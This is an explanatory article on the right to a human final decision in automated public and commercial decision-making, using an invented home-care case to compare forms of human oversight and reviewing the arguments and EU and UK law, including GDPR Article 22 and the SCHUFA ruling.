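# The right to a human final decision in automated decision-making, and when human review is meaningful

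## How an automated decision is made, and where a person can take part

The right to a human final decision is the principle that a person must have the final say when an organisation uses software to make an important decision about someone's life. An automated decision is a decision about a person in which software produces the outcome. Public agencies use software to set benefit payments and hours of home care, insurers use it to approve or refuse treatment, and employers use it to choose whom to hire and dismiss. Many laws now call for some human involvement in such decisions, often under the name "human oversight", but the term covers very different arrangements.

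The following case, including the office, the form and the points, is invented to make the differences easier to see. Joan Pryor is 82, lives alone and has arthritis. After two falls in a year, she applies to her regional care office for help at home.

### From the visit to the score

The office first gathers facts. An assessor visits for an hour, asks questions and watches Mrs Pryor walk to the kitchen. Meanwhile the office's software copies her household details from a population register, which still lists her daughter, who moved out in spring. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, counts such data matching as automation in its own right because it can influence every later decision. A person can do a lot at this stage, such as ask again, look in the bathroom or notice that only one person lives in the house. But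 the assessor has no say over how the office later uses the facts.

Out-of-date records are a realistic worry. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch benefits tool. A public register of algorithms describes it as support for caseworkers, who have the final say. Ombudsman staff suggested that Avola might rely on out-of-date government data for its checks. In a scenario the researchers based on this concern, a caseworker trusts Avola because it seems only to apply the law and does not correct the error, so an eligible person loses the benefit.

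Next the assessor fills in the form. One question is whether the applicant can bathe without help, and the possible answers are "yes", "yes, with equipment" and "no". Mrs Pryor manages with a shower chair on good days, but two or three mornings a week she cannot manage at all. The assessor visited on a good day. She ticks "yes, with equipment" and describes the bad mornings in a notes box, which the scoring software does not process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that a badly worded question can lead to a decision based on too little information, without anyone realising that more was needed.

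The assessor uses judgement to choose an answer, but that judgement can affect the result only through what she enters on the form. If she thinks Mrs Pryor needs more care, she could tick "no", and there is a fair argument for that answer. She would then be influencing the result through her answer, and nothing on file would show that she disagreed with the result she was trying to avoid.

The software then adds up the points: 3 for walking with a frame, 1 for bathing with equipment, 4 for needing help with meals, 3 for needing reminders about medicines, 2 for mild memory loss and 4 for repeated falls. It subtracts 2 because the register shows a relative in the house, which brings the total to 15. Nobody takes part in this step, but people chose the questions and weights months earlier and can revise both for future applicants. A clerk who rechecked the sum would find it correct.

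Finally, the software applies a threshold. In the office's table, a score of 8 to 15 gives five hours of care a week, and 16 to 23 gives ten. Mrs Pryor scored 15, one point short of ten hours. A "no" on bathing would have raised her score to 18, and an accurate household record would have raised it to 17, so either correction alone would have doubled her hours.

The office could have involved a person here by sending scores near a boundary to a member of staff. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), gives the example of a welfare system that finds income records that conflict with what an applicant declared. The system should alert a human operator and, when necessary, hand over the case. The EDPS adds that nobody should assume this will happen. A system that detects high uncertainty may still carry on unless its designers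 built in a way to stop.

How much a person can decide at this point depends on the rule. If a table converts fifteen points into five hours of care, there is nothing to judge. But if an official "may" grant extra care under a statute, the official has to weigh the circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises Australian agencies not to automate this kind of discretion without independent legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise all of it.

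### Fixing the outcome

So far "five hours" is an entry in a database. The final determination makes it Mrs Pryor's entitlement, and the office could arrange this step in several ways.

It could let the software's result take effect at once, with no person making the final decision. Or it could pass the score and the assessor's notes to an officer who sets the hours himself. The score is then decision support, which means he may follow it or not. He reads about the bad mornings in the notes and awards ten hours.

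Suppose instead that the system enters five hours by default. If the officer has authority to replace that figure with ten, he can override the system. If he can only refer the case to a senior panel, he can escalate it, and the panel may reach a different outcome or return the same five hours. The difference between these powers is currently disputed in Australia, where aged care assessors can escalate a case but lack a full override, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*.

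An officer may also have to click "approve" before the letter goes out, on a screen with no other button. This is a nominal sign-off, meaning formal consent from someone who does not, or cannot, affect the outcome. An officer with full authority can also give only nominal approval, by accepting whatever appears because a computer produced it. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under this kind of influence, and cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers could still choose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. Where staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and to supervise it accordingly.

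Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify the officer's role by whether the outcome would take effect without him. He is a gate if Mrs Pryor's letter cannot leave until he clicks, and a switch if it leaves at midnight unless he stops it. An older scale of automation levels puts these two arrangements on adjacent levels, as though the second were only slightly more automated, but Baum and Laux think they differ in kind. They conclude that even a routine compulsory click makes the officer necessary to the process, yet it provides no oversight if he exercises no judgement. A well-prepared person at a switch may protect applicants better, though this depends heavily on the preparation, since the switch gives Mrs Pryor no protection if nobody is watching before midnight.

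### Notice, internal review and appeal

The office now sends its letter. Mrs Pryor will see what went wrong if the letter lists the findings, including "relative in household: yes", but she will have nothing to argue with if it gives only the result, "Level 2, five hours a week". The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers a printout of the result alone insufficient. A proper statement of reasons sets out the findings of fact, explains why the decision-maker preferred this outcome to the alternatives and lists the ways to challenge it. There should also be an audit trail, a record of each step in the decision that users cannot alter. An officer can rewrite the letter in plain English, which doesn't change anyone's hours but may determine whether the applicant finds the mistake. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*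 (2026), two commissioners treat access to meaningful review and enough information to understand a decision as things public bodies owe people, whether or not software is involved.

Mrs Pryor can ask for an internal review, in which the organisation that made the decision reconsiders it. If the reviewer corrects the household record and reruns the calculation, the result is 17 points and ten hours. But suppose the daughter did live there, and Mrs Pryor's complaint was that the form ignores bad mornings. A reviewer who may only correct facts and rerun the same form could do little for her unless he was willing to change the bathing answer.

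An appeal goes to a body independent of the office, such as a tribunal. Tribunals' powers also vary. Some can decide for themselves how much care she needs, while others can only check that the office followed its rules. If the rule itself is the problem, only a tribunal with the wider power can give her more hours. Both routes are available only after the decision, and only if she asks, so an applicant who assumes the computer must be right, or is too ill to write, gets no human consideration through either.

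Review and override are separate powers, though both can end with a person replacing the software's result. In its guidance *Automated decision making* (2026), Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks officials who commission legislation to consider how the two fit together. One question is whether an applicant can seek merits review, a fresh look at whether a decision was right, after an official has substituted a new decision for the system's.

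### One name for different arrangements

Suppose three care offices use software to make decisions. In the first, an assessor enters the data and the software does everything else. In the second, an officer signs each result at the end. In the third, applicants fill in the form online and staff see a case only if someone complains. All three can truthfully tell the public that a human is involved, and could call this human oversight.

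Definitions in the specialist literature vary in the same way. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a study of public benefits in the United States, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) found some definitions in which the person reviews a finished output and keeps or changes it, some in which the person uses the output as a tool, and others in which the person supplies information and the machine makes the final determination. They prefer a broader approach that also involves people, including benefit recipients, in choosing and designing the system.

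Engineers and lawyers often speak of a human in, on or over the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a person in the loop as one who approves each decision, a person on the loop as one who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop as one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In the office handling Mrs Pryor's case, the person over the loop would be the manager who reads monthly totals and adjusts the points table. That manager may do more good than anyone else there without ever hearing of her case. Baum and Laux complain that people use these terms loosely, since "human in the loop" can refer to someone labelling examples for a learning system or to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

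An automated decision has many stages, and it is hard to say which one counts as "the decision". Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, raise this as a problem for European data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Automation early in a process can rule out some outcomes before a person is involved. Even if staff review many cases, software alone may decide the others. If the care office had staff examine every application scoring 8 or more and let software refuse the rest, a person might see most applications, but not that of a man with 7 points. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thought its most significant point was perhaps that the law focuses on the last step and neglects how earlier automated steps shape the choices left to whoever takes it.

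Governments have used this ambiguity. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office ran a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and gave some more scrutiny than others. When campaigners challenged it as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) considers the case typical because, in her account, automation mostly splits a decision into segments and seldom replaces the official entirely.

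She also describes systems in which a person takes part only when the decision may be unfavourable. Norway's immigration directorate automates approvals of some residence and citizenship applications and sends all others to a caseworker. The EU's rules for ETIAS, its travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, follow the same pattern. This design is attractive because it directs staff time to the people with most to lose. It suits home care less well, because a decision can grant only part of the care someone needs. Mrs Pryor needed ten hours and got five, and an office copying Norway would have to decide whether that counts as an approval.

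### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

Mrs Pryor's score came from fixed rules in which people had written every question and set every weight. A statistical model would instead derive the weights from past cases, for instance from the care that thousands of earlier applicants turned out to need, and use them to predict her needs. A language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text, might summarise the assessor's notes and draft a recommendation.

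All three kinds of system raise the question of who decides. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that some specialists would treat simple rule-based systems separately, but they group the three together because the risks overlap. Data can contain errors that a caseworker might have spotted, and software can leave no room for judgement in unusual cases. Rules can also change meaning when programmers turn them into code. When an automated system fails, it tends to harm more people than a mistaken official would, and the cause is harder to find and contest.

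Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing acknowledges in its *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) that it sets the funding level for ongoing home support automatically. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*, the algorithm places each person in one of eight levels by applying rules set out in regulations, and the department is not aware of any AI in the needs assessments.

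The type of software affects what a reviewer has to look for. With fixed rules, an officer can trace the missing point to the bathing question. With a statistical model, the error may come from a pattern in other people's records that fits Mrs Pryor badly, rather than from any single answer. A language model could process the notes box, which the points table ignores, and that would be an improvement. But if its summary left out the bad mornings, an officer who read only the summary would have no sign that anything was missing.

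This raises two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a person must make the final decision at all, since a better form and an accurate register would have got Mrs Pryor her ten hours without anyone's help. The second is, if so, what authority, information, time and independence that person needs for their involvement to be meaningful.

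## Why a person should decide, and the case against

A right to a human decision needs a stronger justification than the mistakes software makes, because better software could prevent many of them. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely, justified it clearly or settled which decisions it should cover. Shany (2023) treats it as a candidate for a new human right and examines the case for it, which consists of moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

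Political support for a right doesn't show that the right is a good idea. The moral case for this one rests on four arguments, based on respect, individual justice, the correction of errors and accountability. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines most of them and thinks none of those he examines justifies a general right.

### Respect

People who argue from respect say that whoever decides how someone will live should be able to understand what the decision means to that person. For Mrs Pryor, a bad morning without help means not washing or asking her daughter to drive over. They add that software can process a record of such a morning but cannot understand what it means to her. If both claims are true, a person should decide.

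Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people raise emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Geddes (2022) objects in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns in a population, whereas courts traditionally tried to know the individual in front of them.

Huq objects that the alternative to software is seldom an ideal official. In a busy welfare office, an official may rank an applicant in minutes. The applicant has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who may simply dislike her, and other people may hear about them. Huq suggests that an impersonal process could protect dignity better, particularly for welfare recipients, who already face stigma. He suspects that the wish to deal with a person is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation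 may not share. Some applicants are really hoping for mercy, but mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it.

This is a good argument against a right to just any human, because an official who spent ninety seconds on a file would satisfy that right without showing the applicant any respect. It is weaker against the original premise, because listening can still be worthwhile even if some people do it badly. But it suggests that the choice should be the applicant's. Mrs Pryor may want to explain her mornings to someone, while her neighbour may prefer typing the same facts into a form to saying them aloud.

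### Individual justice

A points table gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded answers. According to the argument from individual justice, that result will sometimes be wrong, however good the table is, because no form can list in advance every fact that might matter. When a case depends on a fact the designers left out, justice requires considering the person's case on its merits, including that fact. Software that applies a rule, or a pattern from earlier cases, can't do this, so a human must decide.

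Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. He also distinguishes it from consistency and non-discrimination, so a designer could improve a system on both and still not provide individual justice. Laura Davy, a public policy lecturer, recalls in Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* that the American policy researcher Michael Lipsky defended discretion on similar grounds in 1980. He argued that teachers, nurses and social workers use judgement because rules are always incomplete and every client is different.

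Huq doubts that people and machines differ so sharply, because good human judgement also relies on generalisations and software can use evidence about the individual. He adds that the law often makes new facts irrelevant. A driver cannot escape a limit of 50 miles an hour by pointing out that the road was empty, though she could if the law only required her to drive reasonably. Where a statute sets a closed list of relevant facts, an official cannot take any others into account.

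That last point is right about officials, but legislators choose whether to write a closed list. Individual justice gives them a reason to leave room for discretion, for instance by letting an official grant extra care when the table plainly doesn't fit the case. The argument has a weakness that was less visible when Huq and Binns wrote. A language model can read the assessor's notes and respond to a fact that nobody anticipated. Anyone who still insists on a human decision has to explain why one is needed even when the software has taken the unusual fact into account, and the explanation will probably come from respect or accountability.

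Human judgement is also scarce, so someone has to decide who gets it. Binns warns that applying it unevenly creates new inequities. In an earlier seminar, *Human judgements in AI loops*, Binns (2020) warned that organisations might grant human discretion to the privileged and leave the powerless with automated decisions. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege". Her examples include legal services, where the well-off pay for human lawyers and others get cheaper automated approximations, and online platforms, which moderate most posts in bulk but give a select few users human review.

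### Correcting errors

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, who was unable to get federal housing assistance. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. The case illustrates the argument from error correction. Software makes mistakes about individuals, often because a record is wrong, and the individual may be the only one who knows what is wrong with it. If only a person can listen to her explanation and change the result, a person should make the final decision.

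Huq replies that reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 of those errors but wrongly changes 45 of the 900 correct results leaves 105 cases wrong. Huq reads the evidence, which comes largely from criminal justice, as showing that human overrides usually add more errors than they remove.

An agency could reduce the harm by offering review only to people the software refuses, or only to those who narrowly miss a threshold. Huq is sceptical of this too. Wealth, education and class are probably better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the claim. Some of those who appeal will be "Elizabeth Taylors", his name for people the software rightly refused, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from the Catherine Taylors. When an Elizabeth wins, she may take a benefit that a needier applicant could have had. Huq also worries that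 fixing cases one at a time helps an agency keep using a bad system. If the software lacks a relevant fact, he would rather add that fact for everybody.

Huq is right that the total number of errors matters. But repairing the system may take months, and Mrs Pryor needs help with bathing this week. Individual complaints are also one way an agency learns that its system needs repair, as Huq partly concedes when he says they may help diagnose wider problems. He also concedes that agencies can have a financial incentive to leave bad records alone, which is a reason not to rely on them to look for errors themselves.

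Even so, the argument does not fully justify requiring a human final decision. Mrs Pryor needed someone to accept that her daughter had moved out, but either a person or a machine could then have redone the calculation.

### Accountability

When a decision harms someone, somebody should have to explain it, defend it, and either put it right or face the consequences. Software can't do any of these things, so it seems that a person must make the decision. This argument holds only if the person has real control over the outcome, and an organisation can easily name someone as the decision-maker without giving them that control.

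Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the system and the people responsible for it.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for a tool that would recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and, if they agreed, sign and issue the decision. If they disagreed, they would revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. These investigations might improve the tool, but they might also push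 referees with long queues to sign recommendations they would otherwise revise.

People can also shift blame onto the system. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this "agency laundering", which Davy describes in Open Forum as distancing oneself from morally consequential decisions by attributing them to an algorithm. A manager who approved the points table does this by telling Mrs Pryor that "the system" gave her five hours. An office can use both evasions, telling applicants that the computer decided and telling a court that an officer signed.

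Green (2021) concludes that policies requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm algorithms cause. He wants to move the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and then get democratic approval. This addresses Elish's problem by holding responsible the people who had a choice about using the algorithm.

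It may still leave Mrs Pryor without anyone who can explain why she, in particular, got five hours. An officer who had the power to give her ten could reasonably answer for the decision. If he could only pass on the table's result, his signature adds nothing, and the people who wrote and approved the table should answer for the decision instead.

### The case from consistency

If an officer sets Mrs Pryor's hours himself, her care may depend on which officer handles her case. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise". Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* summarises one of their examples, a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years.

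Insurance is a closer comparison, since its staff also read a file and produce a number. *How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, describes an audit that two of its three authors ran at an insurance company. The median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55 per cent. At that difference, two quotes averaging $10,000 would be $7,250 and $12,750. Claims adjusters differed by a median of 43 per cent on identical claims. The authors also asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

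The same person's judgments also vary from one occasion to the next. An assessor may be stricter at the end of a long day, and she will not know it, because she never scores the same applicant twice.

It is much less clear how noisy home care decisions are. Brabers, de Groot and Groenewegen (2019) explain in *Practice variation among home care nurses* that nurses in the Netherlands assess what care a patient needs without guidelines. That leaves plenty of room for disagreement. But *Practice variation in home care nursing* found so few studies of such differences in needs assessment that it widened its search to home care nursing in general, and then to variation in other kinds of care.

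Consistency is useful only if machines are also accurate, and there is long-standing evidence that they often are. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl predicted that mechanical methods would outperform clinicians. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies comparing the two in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that mechanical predictions of human health and behaviour were on average about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and the clinicians did in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, neither had a large advantage. Clinicians' experience didn't close the gap, and they did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview.

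These results are strong, but they cover only part of what a care office does. Grove and colleagues compared ways of combining data but did not test whether a form collects the right data, which was Mrs Pryor's problem. Their comparison also needs an outcome to predict, such as whether a patient relapses. No later event shows how many hours of care a person should have received, since that depends partly on how much a society is willing to provide. The success of statistical formulas does not show that a points table is accurate when a committee chose the weights. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* notes that many of these reviews mix medicine with fields such as finance and education, so it is hard to know how to apply their general findings in a clinic.

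Huq uses federal sentencing in the United States to show what can happen when people gain discretion over a rule. Judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Wider variation does not prove that the new sentences were worse, because some defendants may have deserved the difference. The racial disparities are harder to defend, because the studies controlled for many features of the offender and the crime.

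Davy accepts in Open Forum that a standardised tool, such as the one Australia uses for aged care, delivers consistency. She denies that this makes it fair, especially when the standard is secret and some people's needs do not fit its categories. A table that leaves out bad mornings would leave them out for every applicant in the region, but a single correction to it can also help them all. If forty officers each apply a private standard, unfair ones are harder to detect and correct.

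### A right to a better machine decision

Huq would confine machines to high-volume decisions with enough past data to predict from, such as hiring, bail and welfare. He excludes ethical and causal questions. He also excludes cases where nobody can properly measure the thing to be predicted, and mentions doubts about whether anyone can measure a teacher's contribution or a defendant's propensity to violence.

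Within those limits, Huq rejects two further grounds for a human decision. One is that the state should give reasons when it acts against someone. He answers that the state often gives none, as when police stop a person in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. With software, people supplied reasons earlier, when they chose the data and the target outcome.

The other argument is that the state should judge people on evidence about themselves rather than statistics about a group. Huq partly accepts this. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner can guess that it was blue at noon, but a friend who saw it at noon has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it had been another colour. Huq thinks this difference matters when the state holds people responsible for past acts. If someone risks punishment because of statistics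 about people like her, behaving well won't protect her, so the threat of punishment stops deterring her. He sees no comparable problem with using statistics for predictions.

Huq also considers some wider benefits of human involvement. It slows down the use of state power, which might be valuable with armed drones, and it leaves room for the law to develop. He regards these as reasons to put people at particular points in an institution, which does not require giving each individual a right to a human decision.

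He tentatively proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves the further requirements of due process, privacy and equality for later work.

In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorses this and expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions where these are better than human ones. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing European right has failed both to secure accurate decisions and to protect dignity, but he proposes a different remedy. He wants the law to foster human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop, with more ways for them to shape and contest automated decisions.

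Huq's alternative relies on calibration, which describes how a system performs across many people, so it can still fail an individual. Suppose nine in ten applicants who score 15 points need five hours of care and the tenth needs ten. Even the best possible table could leave the tenth person without enough care. Huq accepts this. He writes that the question to ask about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, and he points out that criminal trials also tolerate some wrongful convictions. But a person who is wrongly convicted can appeal her own case.

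Huq's right would also be difficult to enforce. Mrs Pryor knows about her bad mornings but not the error rate of the points table, and an agency that wanted to keep it from her probably could. According to Davy, Australia's government has not released the technical specifications of its aged care tool despite requests. The right would need inspectors or expert litigants to work, which brings it close to Green's institutional oversight.

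### What people prefer

Many people dislike having machines make decisions, and governments sometimes give way to them. Huq recounts that in 2018, under community pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, after which it found far fewer. In a survey the same year by the consultancy Accenture, a majority of patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but a video call with a doctor is still human care, so the survey is weak evidence about who should decide.

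In experiments on the allocation of scarce resources, laypeople valued impartiality and thought AI more capable of it than humans, yet they preferred a human decision-maker. This preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. People's answers may therefore depend a good deal on which failures they have in mind.

Being able to put one's case to an official may matter regardless of the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others link it to greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, although later researchers have challenged the evidence. On the other side, The Regulatory Review reports that customers who use eBay's fully automated process for disputes between buyers and sellers are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. A dispute over a purchase is very different from a decision about home care, but the example is a reason not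 to assume that people always want a human to make the decision.

### In every case, or on request

Because preferences vary this much, a right to ask for a human is better than a rule that imposes one. The argument from respect also favours a right to ask, since forcing Mrs Pryor's neighbour to discuss her bathing with an official would do nothing for her dignity. The argument from errors supports a right to ask someone to check a wrong fact and correct it. Agencies should sometimes act without a request, for instance when two records conflict, but a person need not approve every accurate result.

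When a statute requires an official to weigh someone's circumstances, that weighing is the decision, and on Binns's view individual justice requires a person to do it every time. When the law sets outcomes by a fixed table, the argument supports giving a person the power to make exceptions. A right to request an exception is not quite enough, because the applicants with the most unusual needs may be too ill or too deferential to use it. Staff who meet them should also be able to raise their cases.

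Accountability applies to every decision, whether or not anyone complains. It requires a person who can be made to answer for the decision, and when a fixed points table determines the outcome, that should usually be whoever approved the table. Accountability is a reason to have a human decide each case only if that human could have decided differently.

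## Which laws require a person to decide

Europe's version of the rule began in France. The French data protection act of January 1978 barred courts from relying at all on an automated profile of someone's personality when judging their behaviour. Public offices and companies could use such a profile, provided it was not the only basis for the decision. The act also let people find out and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them.

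The rule for offices and companies was easy to satisfy, because an official who read the profile, added a sentence of his own and signed had arguably given the decision a second basis.

The European Union took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive. Explaining a draft in 1992, the European Commission warned that the output of sophisticated software looks objective, so an official may give it too much weight and give up his own responsibility. But Article 15 covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it didn't cover an official who deferred to the software. It also applied only to software that evaluated someone's personal characteristics, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Member states had to write the directive into their own laws, and did so in different ways. In the UK, people who wanted to stop an organisation from making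 decisions about them by software alone had to send it a written notice.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly across the EU since May 2018, replaced the directive. Its Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A decision on Mrs Pryor's home care would qualify too, because it fixes what she is entitled to. Even a simple points table counts if nobody considers its result. Regulators and judges, including the Dutch judges who heard cases brought by Uber drivers, have had to work out how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article.

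Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. European data protection authorities don't consider an automated decision necessary for a contract if the organisation could reach the same goal by a less intrusive method.

The safeguards depend on which exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Someone who agrees to an automated decision can therefore still ask for a person to intervene afterwards. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must contain "suitable" safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. The preamble mentions human intervention here too, but it only guides interpretation.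 A public care office would most likely rely on this exception, so Mrs Pryor's access to a human would depend largely on her country's law.

Her application also contains information about arthritis, falls and memory loss. Article 22 sets stricter limits on solely automated decisions based on health or other sensitive data. These decisions require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

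For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR was a ban or a right that people had to invoke. If people had to invoke it, a lender could automate every refusal and involve a person only when someone objected, which would not help applicants who didn't know that software had decided. The wording supports reading it as a right to be invoked, since the article speaks of a "right" and sits in the chapter on individual rights. A police data directive adopted the same year says that member states must prohibit such decisions, which suggests that the legislators would have used similar wording in Article 22 if they had intended a ban.

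The structure of Article 22 suggests that it is a prohibition, not just a right to object. Requiring explicit consent for an automated decision would be odd if organisations could make one about anybody who had not yet objected. The data protection authorities took this view, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice agreed, holding that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person invokes it.

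### When a score is the decision

The court settled that point in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how scoring worked, but withheld the details of its method as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied information and its customers decided whether to lend.

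A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing a loan applicant's score could itself be an automated decision. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks that received a low score almost always refused the loan.

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had not decided anything, while the bank, which had decided, might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. An organisation could also avoid Article 22 by splitting the process in two.

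The judgment makes nominal sign-off much less useful as a way around the law. If a bank turns people down whenever their score is low, the decision has effectively been made before the file reaches the employee who signs off on it. The judgment also comes close to the Commission's 1992 concern, since it covers cases where people are free to disagree with software but hardly ever do.

The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, or how a lender could show that its staff had considered each case and agreed with the score on the merits. The case also involved two companies, whereas in Mrs Pryor's office a single organisation calculates the score and sets the hours, so nobody can blame an outside supplier. But the court's concern about avoidance applies there too, and it would be strange if an office could escape Article 22 by carrying out both steps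 itself.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments intended to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would remove the phrase "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. Instead, it would allow decisions with significant effects to be based solely on automated processing, but only in the three situations that are exceptions today. The contract exception would apply even where a person could have made the decision.

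EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two wordings are logically close, since both require a contract, a law or consent. The difference could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. But the new contract test would probably have more practical effect. A lender with enough staff to assess applications may now struggle to show that full automation is "necessary", whereas under the proposal having those staff would no longer count against it. Applicants could still ask for a person after a refusal, so the change would mostly move human involvement from before the decision to after it.

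National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the structure's removal from an early Council text. In April the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the next draft, explained that several governments had asked to preserve the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22. But the looser contract test survived in the preamble. The May draft, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), states that an organisation may automate a decision even though a human could also take it. It adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one, so a human decision is no longer among the alternatives compared.

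None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should have its position in February. Reaching it may take time, since the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy in its *Ranking* of members of the Parliament. So in December 2026 the 2018 text of Article 22 still applies, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA.

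### The UK's switch to permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since gone further than the Commission proposes. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions without relying on a contract, a law or explicit consent. They still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and they must provide safeguards.

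Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision can count as solely automated even when a person is part of the process. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

Under Article 22B, an organisation still can't let software alone make a significant decision based on sensitive data, including health data, unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bars solely automated decisions that depend on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime. An online lender that uses only financial records has therefore gained much more freedom than a home care office that uses health data.

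Under Article 22C, anyone subject to a significant automated decision must be able to get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply even when a law authorises the automation, whereas the GDPR leaves the safeguards in that case to the authorising law. If Mrs Pryor lived in England and software alone set her hours under such a law, Article 22C would give her a clearer right to human intervention than the GDPR does. She would still have to ask for it, and the five hours could take effect in the meantime.

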